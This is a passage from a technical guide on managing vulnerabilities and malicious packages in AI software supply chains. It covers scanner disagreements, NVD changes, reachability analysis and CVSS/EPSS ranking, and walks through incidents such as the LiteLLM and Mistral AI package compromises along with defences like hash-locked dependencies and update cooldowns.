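Scanners that compare package names also miss code copied from another project. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (2025) describes how an unsafe design spread this way among inference servers, the programs that run trained models and answer requests.

Inference servers often split their work between several processes that send each other messages. In 2024 a security company found that Meta's Llama Stack used pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, to turn incoming messages into objects without checking who had sent them. Pickle can run code while it rebuilds an object, so an attacker who could send a message might be able to take control of the machine.

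The researchers then found nearly identical code in other inference servers. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both of those projects. By November 2025, the results were as follows:

| Project | CVE record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with the safer JSON format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
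| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages are genuine |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

SGLang users would not have received an alert from vLLM's vulnerability record, because SGLang contained vLLM's code without depending on the vLLM package. An SBOM would not have helped either, since it lists SGLang under its own name. Oligo Security has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product that watches for this kind of behaviour, but four projects' fixes and CVE records support them.

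Teams can look for copied flaws by searching an inference server's source code for comments such as "adapted from", then checking the original project's advisories as well. They can also search for pickle in any code that handles network messages. Whatever these searches find, the ports that the server's processes use should accept connections only from the machines that need them. The researchers found thousands of internet-facing connections using the same messaging library, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers.

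### Why scanners disagree

Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, gave five tools the same list of packages and exact versions. They compared the results with 1,000 entries from the OSV database, each of which linked one flaw to one version of a package. For the 250 entries from PyPI, the tools performed very differently:

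| Tool | OSV entries found | Share found | Other flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 237 | 95% | 119 |
| Trivy | 234 | 94% | 90 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 | 86% | 320 |
| OSS Index | 195 | 78% | 172 |
| Dependency-Track | 172 | 69% | 89 |

Some of the flaws in the last column may be real ones that OSV lacked, so the column is not a count of false alarms. The test also could not show which flaws OSV misses, because it used OSV's records as the correct answers.

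Some of the disagreement comes from how flaws and packages are named. Only 203 of the 250 Python entries had a CVE number, so a tool that recognised only CVE numbers could have found at most 81 percent. OSS Index and Dependency-Track both scored below that, so missing CVE numbers may explain some of the entries they missed. A library can also have several package names, such as opencv-python and opencv-python-headless, and a database may list a flaw under only one of them.

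Tools also differ in how they interpret version ranges. If an advisory covers everything before version 1.4.0, one tool may include the test release 1.4.0-alpha.1 and another may ignore it. Results can also change over time because databases add and correct entries every day. The researchers rebuilt their reference list after the tests to make sure it had not changed. When they repeated the experiment later, small changes in the data altered several tools' results.

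Two tools with similar scores can still miss different flaws. Across all four registries in the test, Dependency-Track found 907 of the 1,000 entries and Snyk found 902. Snyk missed 96 of the entries that Dependency-Track found but caught 91 others, so together they found 998. A second scanner that uses different data is therefore worth running on an important system.

Running two scanners instead of one helps less with some pairs than with others. Zhou and colleagues found that Grype and Trivy reported almost the same number of flaws across four languages (5,615 and 5,555), but their totals for Python projects differed more, at 148 and 109.

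### What NIST stopped adding

Scanners that depend on NVD lost some of their data in April 2026, when NIST (2026) stopped trying to add scores and product lists to every CVE record. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025 but still could not keep up. NIST's total is about three times the number of 2025 records that Trend Micro counted as fully analysed, perhaps because it includes older records or less complete work.

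Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and tools for remote access

Other records still appear in NVD, but NIST does not plan to enrich them soon. It also set aside its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026. If the CNA has already given a flaw a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. It re-analyses a changed record only if it knows the change affects the details NIST added.

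Inference servers and agent frameworks do not obviously belong to any of the critical categories. Some will qualify because the government uses them or a critical product depends on them, but an operator cannot count on it. A scanner that matches on NVD's product names will miss any flaw whose record lacks them. Scanners that use GitHub's or OSV's package data should miss fewer flaws, since those databases do their own linking of flaws to packages.

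If a flaw has no severity score, a scanner may show it as "unknown" or leave it out of a list limited to high and critical flaws. The person ranking the alerts should read the advisories for these flaws, because a missing score does not mean a flaw is minor.

### Silent fixes and late advisories

A scanner cannot warn about a flaw before an advisory exists, even if a fixed version is already available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 CVE records for packages in Maven, the main Java registry. It classed 361 fixes, or 43 percent, as silent, meaning that the code change had no public link to information about the vulnerability.

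This percentage leaves out silently fixed flaws that never received a CVE number, so the true share is probably higher. A scanner that relies on published advisories may miss those flaws.

Hasan and colleagues could establish the full order of events for 593 of the records. In 82 percent of these, the fixed version came out before NVD published the flaw, so users could have updated but had no alert telling them to. In the other 18 percent, NVD published the flaw first, and users waited between a few days and more than four months for a fixed version. This order was almost the same whether or not the fix was silent. The study covers only Java packages, so the percentages may differ for Python.

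Advisories can also be late because of how they reach GitHub. Help Net Security reports that, after mid-2022, GitHub typically reviewed advisories from a project's own maintainers within two days of the fixed version's release. For advisories imported from NVD, the median delay was 28 days. These figures end in 2025, before the surge of 2026 lengthened GitHub's queue.

To catch late advisories, an operator should compare the saved component list with the databases every day, even when the software has not changed. For packages that handle data from strangers, it also helps to read the release notes and install routine updates without waiting for an alert.

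### Discarding matches that do not apply

Many alerts correctly identify a vulnerable package version but are irrelevant to the program. Zhou and colleagues checked the combined Grype and Trivy reports for 16 projects in four languages by hand. They could confirm only 9 of the 113 reported flaws, a false alarm rate of 92 percent. In most of the other cases, the project had the vulnerable package but did not use the vulnerable code. They confirmed 4 of the 28 alerts for the four Python projects, all in beets, a music organiser. With so few projects, the exact percentage is not a reliable guide to other software.

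Some alerts are easy to dismiss:

- The same flaw appears twice under different identifiers.
- A Linux distribution has already added the fix to its older version.
- Only the programmers' own computers have the package, and the deployed system does not.
- The flaw affects only an operating system that the service does not use.

Sometimes the supplier has already checked whether a flaw affects its product. It can publish its conclusion and reasons in a machine-readable format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). For example, it might state that the product contains a vulnerable library but cannot run the vulnerable part. As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX only conveys the statement. The statement is only as reliable as the supplier's analysis.

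Each dismissal should include a reason, a name and a date. A flaw that did not matter in March may matter in June if someone has turned on a new feature.

### Reachability

Reachable code is code that a program can run. To check whether a vulnerable function is reachable, a tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and looks for a path from the program's starting point to that function. The tool also needs the name of the vulnerable function. Advisories often omit it, so a person may have to work it out from the fix.

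Checking which functions a program uses can reduce the number of alerts. In the projects that Zhou and colleagues examined, it cut the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all 9 that they had confirmed. They say this removed 61.9 percent of the false alarms, although those counts imply 68 percent. Of the remaining 42 alerts, 33 were false. For JavaScript, *SCARVA* (2026) cites a tool, VulTracer, that removed 94 percent of the false alarms from npm's own scanner.

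A reachable function may still be harmless in a particular system. *SCARVA* gives the example of the MongoDB database, which contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli. MongoDB has a path to that code, but its default settings never select it. A call graph does not show this, so someone has to check the settings.

The more dangerous mistake is to call code unreachable when the program does run it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this on two Python programs. They built call graphs with a tool called Joern, then ran the programs and recorded which functions were used:

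| Program | Functions called unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains | 24 | 19 |

In asciinema, a security scanner found problems in five functions that the call graph showed no path to. All five ran, but anyone who trusted the graph would have dismissed them.

Such mistakes are likely in Python because a program can choose what to call while it is running. When someone starts a recording, asciinema stores the class for that command in a variable and later runs whatever the variable contains. Joern did not connect the two steps, so it also missed everything the command went on to call. Four missing links of this kind accounted for 50 of the 113 wrongly labelled functions. AI software often works in a similar way, for instance when a settings file names the type of model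 to load.

The error rates are probably not typical of Python programs, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested only one tool and deliberately chose two programs for which Joern disagreed with a call graph made by hand. But the test shows that an "unreachable" label can be wrong for most of a program. It also makes the last row of the OpenSSL table less certain. The researchers in the OpenSSL study confirmed the paths they found by running code, but their call graphs may have missed others.

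For Python, it is safer to treat "unreachable" as "unknown". Such a flaw can go lower in the queue, but the call graph alone is not enough reason to remove it. Running the service's tests with a coverage tool, which records the lines that run, gives better evidence. If the vulnerable function runs, it is reachable, but if it does not, the tests may have missed it.

### Ranking by CVSS and EPSS

GitHub compared its reviewed advisories for 2025 with CISA's KEV catalogue and found 18 flaws that attackers were known to have used. It also sorted the advisories by CVSS severity and by EPSS, the forecast of exploitation. Dividing the number of exploited flaws in each group by the group's size gives its yield:

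| Advisories selected | Number | Exploited flaws included | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed in 2025 | 4,101 | 18 | 0.4% |
| Critical by CVSS | 392 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Critical or high by CVSS | 1,629 | 16 | 1.0% |
| Critical by EPSS | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Critical or high by EPSS | 107 | 15 | 14.0% |
| Moderate or above by EPSS | 328 | 18 | 5.5% |

Someone who fixed every flaw that CVSS rates critical or high would fix about 102 flaws for each one that attackers had used, compared with about 7 using EPSS. The CVSS group includes one more exploited flaw than the EPSS group, but also 1,522 more advisories. The wider EPSS group of 328 advisories includes all 18 exploited flaws, while the group that CVSS rates critical is larger and includes only 8.

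These figures probably make EPSS look better at prediction than it is. News of an attack can raise a flaw's EPSS score, and GitHub does not give the date of the scores it used. If it collected them at the end of the year, some may already have reflected the attacks they appear to predict. A fair test would use each flaw's score from the day its advisory appeared, before any known attack.

The comparison also includes only 18 exploited flaws, and CISA's catalogue misses many others. The difference between 15 and 16 is therefore too small to matter, but the difference between 107 and 1,629 advisories is large enough to be useful.

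EPSS also leaves some flaws out. GitHub's EPSS groups contain 3,717 advisories, 384 fewer than GitHub reviewed, probably because EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE number. This is a bigger problem for AI software. About a fifth of the advisories for AI tools on PyPI in early 2026 had no CVE number, so a queue sorted by EPSS could put all of them at the bottom.

CVSS scores can depend on who assigned them. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for the original flaw in Llama Stack, 6.3 (moderate) and 9.3 (critical). A team that fixes only high and critical flaws would have fixed this one only if it used the second score.

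### Exposure to untrusted input

Neither score accounts for how a particular system is set up, so an operator also has to trace where the data that reaches the vulnerable code comes from. In an AI system, untrusted input includes prompts, uploaded images, web pages that an agent reads, documents that a search tool retrieves, and model files from the internet.

Network access matters just as much. The attacks on Ray succeeded because many users had exposed a service meant for a private network to the public internet. An operator should therefore check which ports are actually open, since the network plan may be out of date.

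A sensible order for the queue is:

1. flaws that attackers are known to use, in code that strangers can reach
2. other flaws that strangers can reach without logging in, especially if they allow someone to run code or read secrets
3. remaining flaws with a high EPSS score
4. everything else, in order of CVSS score

A flaw can move up the list of fixes if the affected component holds passwords or customer data, or can control other machines, and move down if an attacker would first need an account.

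### A worked queue

Suppose a small service answers questions about photographs. Visitors upload an image and type a question on a web page. A web server passes both to an inference server on a machine with a GPU. Staff can log in to a dashboard. The service, its flaws and all the numbers below are invented.

| Step | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Run two scanners and combine their alerts | 46 |
| Merge identifiers for the same flaw | 35 |
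| Remove flaws that the Linux distribution has fixed | 26 |
| Remove packages that are not in the deployed system | 20 |
| Remove flaws that affect only Windows | 16 |
| Add unsafe copied code found by searching the source | 17 |

A reachability tool marks nine of the 17 as unreachable, but all nine stay in the queue. The first seven places are:

| Place | Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
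| 1 | Image decoder bundled in a Python package, with known attacks | 8.8 | 60% | Any visitor who uploads a photo |
| 2 | Web server reveals private files | 7.5 | 4% | Any visitor |
| 3 | Copied messaging code in the inference server | None | None | Anyone on the internal network |
| 4 | Dashboard fails to check who is an administrator | 8.8 | 1% | Anyone with a staff login |
| 5 | Library can run code hidden in a model file | 9.8 | 0.3% | Whoever supplies the model |
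| 6 | GPU driver gives a user full control of the machine | 7.8 | 0.1% | Someone with an account on that machine |
| 7 | Array library crashes on unusual sizes | 7.5 | 0.1% | No outsider, since the program sets the sizes |

Sorting by CVSS alone would put the model-loading flaw first. It is fifth here because the service loads a single model that its staff have checked. If visitors could choose their own models, it would move to second. The copied messaging code has no scores, so a queue that depended on scores would probably leave it out. Blocking the port from other machines might take a few minutes, so staff could do that while they work on the image decoder instead of waiting for the messaging code's turn.

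The other ten flaws have low EPSS scores and strangers can't reach them, so they can wait for the next routine update. If a flaw has no fix yet, Mandl and Mandl suggest reducing the risk in some other way, or accepting it and recording that decision. In this service, reducing the risk could mean turning off a vulnerable feature until a fixed version comes out.

### Checking the result

After an update, the operator should list the package versions again from inside the running service. An updated lock file does not prove that anyone has rebuilt the container image, and a program that has not restarted may still have the old library in memory. For the image decoder, ranked first, the operator should check the Python package's version rather than the operating system's. A new scan should no longer report the flaw, and the service's usual tests should still pass.

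The scanner needs checking too. One simple way is to add an old package with a well-known flaw to a test image and see whether an alert appears.

Several signs suggest that the process has gone wrong:

- The number of components suddenly falls. The tool may have failed to read a file, as happened with npm's lock files.
- The scan never reports a flaw in a compiled library inside a Python package. It may not be looking for them.
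- The reachability tool finds almost nothing reachable. In asciinema, Joern reached only 11 of 134 functions.
- An alert disappears although nobody has updated or dismissed anything. Someone may have corrected the advisory, or the scanner may have stopped recognising the package's name.
- A flaw returns whenever someone rebuilds the service. The fix probably went into the running copy and not into the files used to build it.
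- Every flaw in the queue has a CVE number. The process is probably missing copied code and advisories without one.
- Hundreds of flaws share the top priority. The ranking is then no help in deciding what to fix first.

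## Updating packages without installing malicious ones

Fixing a known flaw usually means installing a newer version of a package, but that version can be malicious. Attackers who take over a project's publishing account can release malware under the project's name, and the people who update fastest install it first. Anyone who runs an AI system therefore has to decide how quickly to update as well as what to update.

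### Why most malicious packages have no CVE number

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* prohibit CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a fake package written to steal passwords should never get a CVE record. If someone alters a genuine product to make it malicious, for example by publishing a poisoned release of a real package, a CNA may assign a CVE number but does not have to.

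CNAs sometimes issue CVE records for malicious packages. GitHub issued one, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), for a malicious release of Guardrails AI, a framework for checking what goes into and comes out of language models. One record can cover a very large attack. GitLab's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) describes 84 malicious versions of 42 packages under a single CVE number. The category for such records, MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* (2006), has only 555 entries from all years, and some of those are not CVE records.

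Most malicious packages appear in other lists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a public collection called malicious-packages, with entry numbers that begin with MAL. For example, the poisoned release of Mistral AI's Python package is OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026). Python's advisory database lists the LiteLLM attack as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*. GitHub also publishes malware advisories. These long covered only npm, but in July 2026 GitHub began importing OpenSSF's reports too, according to its *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026).

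A scanner that looks only for CVE records will miss most of these packages. GitHub's alerts for malicious packages are off until a project's owner turns them on. Even then, an alert often comes too late to prevent the installation. OSV published its entry for Mistral AI's package at least about two hours after PyPI had removed the release, so the entry was useful mainly for finding machines that already had the release.

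### Counting malicious packages

GitHub gives these yearly totals for its malware advisories, all for npm:

| Year | Malware advisories published |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,433 |
| 2023 | 1,703 |
| 2024 | 4,268 |
| 2025 | 7,197 |

The 2022 total includes old cases that GitHub added when it started the series, so the drop in 2023 does not mean that attackers lost interest. GitHub attributes the 69 percent rise in 2025 to large campaigns such as Shai-Hulud, a worm (malicious code that spreads by itself from one package to others). Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud compromised more than 1,000 npm packages. If each got one advisory, Shai-Hulud accounts for over a third of the 2025 increase in GitHub's count.

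Other organisations' totals are so different that they must be counting different things:

| Who counted | Period | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, npm only | 2025 | 7,197 |
| ReversingLabs, a security company | 2025 | More than 10,000 |
| Sonatype, a security company | October–December 2025 | 394,877 |
| OpenSourceMalware, a threat database | All years, to May 2026 | 161,416 |
| Sonatype | All years, to June 2026 | 1.8 million |

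A single campaign can distort a year's count of malicious packages. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* says that nearly 89 percent of the year's malicious packages came in the last quarter, largely from one highly automated campaign. It also says that the quarter's total was 476 percent higher than that of the previous three quarters combined, which implies a share of about 85 percent. Leaving out the last quarter reduces Sonatype's 2025 total from roughly 450,000 packages to between 50,000 and 70,000, depending on which figure is used.

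The volume of malicious packages was still high in 2026. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* puts npm's share of second-quarter malware at 96.6 percent. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026), which covers 1 January to 18 May, reports a median of 1,000 threat reports added to its database each week. Most of the new packages were fakes rather than hijacked releases of real ones, which made up less than a tenth of weekly reports for most of the first quarter. But one group, TeamPCP, was responsible for 64 percent of the malicious packages with more than 10,000 downloads a week and 84 percent of those with more than a million. The number of malicious packages is therefore a poor measure of how many people were at risk.

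GitHub's total of malware advisories for 2026 will not be comparable with its earlier totals. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, its database now covers eight registries and language collections, and the first imports may have added years of old reports at once. A fair comparison would include only npm and leave out the imported reports. GitHub publishes the advisories without a person reading each one, because a slow review would give attackers more time, so it will have to withdraw some that turn out to be wrong. Adding GitHub's count to OpenSSF's would count many reports twice, because more than half of the new npm reports OpenSSF receives each month come from GitHub.

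### torchtriton, December 2022

An early attack on AI software exploited an unregistered package name, without breaking into any account. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions released every day, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. The attacker registered that name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. When users installed a nightly build, pip searched both places and downloaded the attacker's copy.

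The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December. When imported, it collected environment variables, SSH keys (which can be used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Registering the original name first would have prevented the attack. Users could also have stopped it by checking the file against a known hash.

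This kind of attack, called dependency confusion, is still a risk for any company that keeps private packages on its own server and also lets pip search PyPI.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. The attack on it began in Trivy, a scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded the latest version of Trivy each time it ran a scan.

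Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run the company behind LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses:

- The build did not specify an exact version of Trivy.
- The passwords for publishing releases were permanent ones, stored in environment variables.
- Tests, scans and publishing all ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read those passwords.

On 24 March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious code looked for SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

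The first version ran its malicious code only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. The second also contained a `.pth` file, which Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even if the victim never used LiteLLM. A mistake in that file made each copy of the malicious code start another until the computer froze.

The mistake helped expose the attack. A developer at the research company FutureSearch got the malicious version six minutes after its upload, because a coding tool had started a package that depended on LiteLLM. The developer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to investigate the frozen laptop and reported the attack, according to FutureSearch.

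Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since its staff carried out the quarantine. FutureSearch's smaller download count is consistent with them because it covers only 46 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their version.

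The number of organisations affected was certainly much smaller than the 119,000 downloads, because one company's build system can download a package many times a day. Mirrors also add to download counts, since many of them automatically copy everything on PyPI, according to a post in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum. Their effect is greatest for obscure packages with a few hundred downloads, and they could hardly account for 119,000.

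LiteLLM's official container image installed exact versions of its dependencies, so people who used it were safe. People with an existing lock file were safe too. The LiteLLM project would probably have prevented the theft if it had used an exact version of Trivy or kept its publishing credentials away from the scanner.

### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, May 2026

On 11 May, TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. This was part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which had been under way since late April, according to OpenSourceMalware. The attack combined several weaknesses in TanStack's build system:

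1. The attacker proposed a change to the code. TanStack's settings let the proposed code run with more access than a stranger should have.
2. That code left altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. TanStack's real release process loaded those files.
4. The malicious code read a short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish the 84 versions within about six minutes.

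An outside researcher noticed the malicious TanStack releases within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, and npm removed the files later that evening. By then the worm had reached other projects. About three hours after the TanStack releases, malicious npm packages appeared under the name of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. These did not work because they tried to run a missing file.

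The Python release, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. It appeared at about 00:05 UTC on 12 May, according to Averlon's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package*, and was available for roughly three to four hours. When a program on Linux imported the package, the malicious code downloaded a second file and ran it in the background. The file was called `transformers.pyz`, which resembles the name of a popular AI library. Mistral (2026) says the malware collected credentials from common locations. The company traced the attack to a developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure.

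Mistral AI normally published its package through a system with short-lived credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* says the malicious upload bypassed that system and matched no code change or release in the project's repository. Another credential must therefore still have been able to publish. Removing it would have blocked this route, and a waiting period before installing new npm releases on the developer's device might have stopped the worm earlier.

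The malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, followed at about 01:00 UTC. Security researchers found it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package*. The security company Gurucul reports that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs in several of the organisation's repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets needed to publish on PyPI. A token with fewer permissions, or a rule that a second person must approve each release, could have stopped the attack.

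The project saw no requests to its own servers from the malicious version. This is only weak evidence that users' data wasn't stolen, since stolen data would normally go to a server the attacker controls.

GitLab's database also has a second malware entry for each of these two Python packages. The second entries share the same text, about charting packages and npm accounts, and are probably mistakes. Anyone counting entries would count each package twice.

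Uninstalling a malicious release is not enough, because the attacker may already have the credentials. LiteLLM and Mistral AI both told affected users to replace every secret accessible from the affected machine. Attackers can also use a stolen publishing token to poison more packages, which is how these campaigns spread. The damage can take weeks to investigate. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says the attack reached the company on 11 May and that an outside investigation began on 1 June. It found no evidence that anyone had altered the software Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

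### Defences and their limits

A lock file with hashes is the most useful protection for someone who runs an application. It makes the installer use only the listed versions and reject any file whose contents have changed. `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` produce this kind of file. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` does not record hashes.

An exact version number alone can be misleading. In October 2026, attackers altered some copies of version 3.0.123 of Rank Math SEO PRO, a WordPress plugin. Only copies downloaded during a period of about eleven hours contained malware, so a hash could show which sites were affected but the version number could not.

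If someone creates or updates a lock file during an attack, it will record the malicious file, and later installs will keep using that file for as long as a server supplies it. A library's lock file also doesn't protect people who install the library. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 (88 percent) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Most set only a minimum version.

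A private mirror is an organisation's own copy of the packages it uses. Its operators can hold back new releases until someone has checked them. But a mirror can keep supplying a malicious release after PyPI has removed it, which is why Mistral AI told users to check their mirrors, caches and container images.

PyPI recommends that maintainers publish through Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved build process a short-lived credential instead of a permanent password. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. That is likely but not certain, because TanStack used the same kind of system and an attacker stole the credential while the release process was running. At LiteLLM, the compromised scanner shared an environment with the publishing step, so it might also have been able to steal a short-lived credential.

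Isolating the publishing step is therefore just as important. LiteLLM now plans to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. Projects can also require a person to approve each release, specify exact versions of their build tools, and prevent strangers' code from running with access to secrets.

A signed build record, or attestation, identifies the source code and build process that produced a file. It would have made the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral AI releases look suspicious, since neither came from the project's normal process. It would not have helped with TanStack, because the malicious versions were published under the project's genuine identity. Even a valid record therefore doesn't show that a package is safe, and a record helps only if someone, or the installer, checks it.

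The table shows how these defences would probably have worked in each case. The row for build records assumes that the project signed all its normal releases and that users refused anything else.

| Defence | torchtriton | LiteLLM | Mistral AI (PyPI) | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lock file with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Probably | Only with no other way to publish | No |
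| Checking signed build records | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Waiting three days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How long malicious releases last

A lock file only postpones the decision about new versions, because someone has to update it eventually. With a waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, the installer ignores releases younger than a certain age. In uv, `exclude-newer = "P3D"` sets a three-day wait. PyPI announced an equivalent setting for pip 26.1, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`.

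Recent attacks on well-known packages lasted only a few hours:

| Release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, a package for a telephone service | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | About 3 to 4 hours |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Found within about 2 hours |
| torchtriton (2022) | About 5 days |

A one-day wait would have avoided all four of the 2026 releases in the table. A three-day wait leaves some margin for weekends and slower discoveries, though it would have protected only some of torchtriton's users. The sample is small, and it favours short waits because people notice attacks on popular packages quickly and it can't include attacks that are still undiscovered.

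Waiting is much less useful against fake packages. OpenSourceMalware points out that a fake with a name similar to a real package's can stay online past any waiting period, and that some fakes are harmless at first and become malicious in a later update. The defence is to check the name, publisher and project history before adding a new dependency.

Waiting to install new releases remains useful as long as scanners find most attacks. Researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI, and an outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx after reports from people it trusts. However, a malicious release that only victims would notice could last longer if fewer people installed it early. In the LiteLLM case, a victim's frozen laptop led to one of the reports.

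### How long attackers take to use a published flaw

While a team waits to update, the version it is using may contain a known flaw. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future says the average time attackers took to exploit vulnerabilities fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). If every flaw were exploited that quickly, waiting three days to update would be too dangerous.

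VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days from a CVE record to the first evidence of exploitation, which is very different from Recorded Future's figure. Both companies report that attackers have become faster, but they can't be describing the same set of flaws. Recorded Future may be counting only flaws that attackers pursued immediately, or measuring the time needed to produce a working attack.

According to VulnCheck, attackers used 116 flaws in the first half of 2026 before the CVE record was a day old and 191 within 31 days, while the CVE catalogue gained nearly 35,000 records. A three-day delay in updating would therefore have mattered for roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent of published flaws, counting only those with known attacks. These include some of the most dangerous flaws.

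The waiting period is also often over before the user hears about the flaw, because it starts when the fixed version comes out and the advisory may appear weeks later. Attackers can find the flaw before the advisory by comparing the old and new versions. Waiting therefore leaves users exposed to silently fixed flaws, since they get no alert that would prompt them to make an exception.

### Comparing the two risks

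For the photograph service in the previous section's example, suppose that either kind of attack would cost the owners $500,000, that one in 50,000 new releases is malicious, and that waiting three days before installing would avoid all the malicious ones. These numbers are invented. Installing a release immediately then has an expected cost of $10, which is $500,000 divided by 50,000.

The expected cost of waiting is:

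chance that attackers use the flaw during the wait × chance that they reach this service × $500,000

EPSS estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days, so a tenth of that is a rough estimate for three days. If attacks are already known, the chance is 100 percent.

| Update | Attackers use the flaw within three days | They reach this service | Expected cost of waiting |
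|---|---|---|---|
| New features only | 0 | – | $0 |
| Array library, EPSS 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | $0.05 |
| Staff dashboard, EPSS 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500 | $1 |
| Web server, EPSS 4% | 0.4% | 1 in 20 | $100 |
| Image decoder, known attacks | 100% | 1 in 20 | $25,000 |

Waiting is better whenever its expected cost is below $10, so the team should delay the first three updates and install the other two immediately.

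Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If malicious releases were ten times as common, installing immediately would cost $100, and it would tie with waiting for the web server. If they were ten times rarer, the two options would tie for the dashboard. For the image decoder, the choice is clear under either assumption. Dividing EPSS by ten probably makes waiting look too safe, because attacks tend to cluster soon after publication. When the choice is unclear and strangers can reach the software, it is better to treat the update as urgent.

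Suppose a malicious release would do as much damage as an attack through the old flaw. The choice between updating now and waiting then depends only on whether the new release is more likely to be malicious than the old flaw is to be exploited during the wait. But a malicious package on a build server that holds publishing passwords could do far more damage than a flaw in an isolated service, which would be a reason to wait longer before updating that server.

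### A rule for updates

A workable policy is:

1. Install everything from a lock file with hashes, and let new versions into it only after three days.
2. Make an exception if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are known to use or that strangers can reach without logging in. Install that fix the same day.
3. For other security fixes, wait out whatever remains of the three days. If the flaw is worrying, turn off the affected feature or block access to it in the meantime.

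The exception to the waiting period should depend on an advisory from the maintainers or a reviewed one from GitHub, since an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in a malicious release's notes. GitHub's Dependabot and a similar update tool, Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. A team that wants to hold back less urgent security fixes has to change that setting.

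Even an urgent fix deserves a few minutes of checking before installation. Someone should confirm that the version number matches the advisory and that the project's public repository has a corresponding release. The malicious LiteLLM and Mistral AI versions would both have failed the release check. If the project signs its build records, someone should check those too. The first installation should be on a machine without valuable credentials, although malware that activates only on particular systems may do nothing there.

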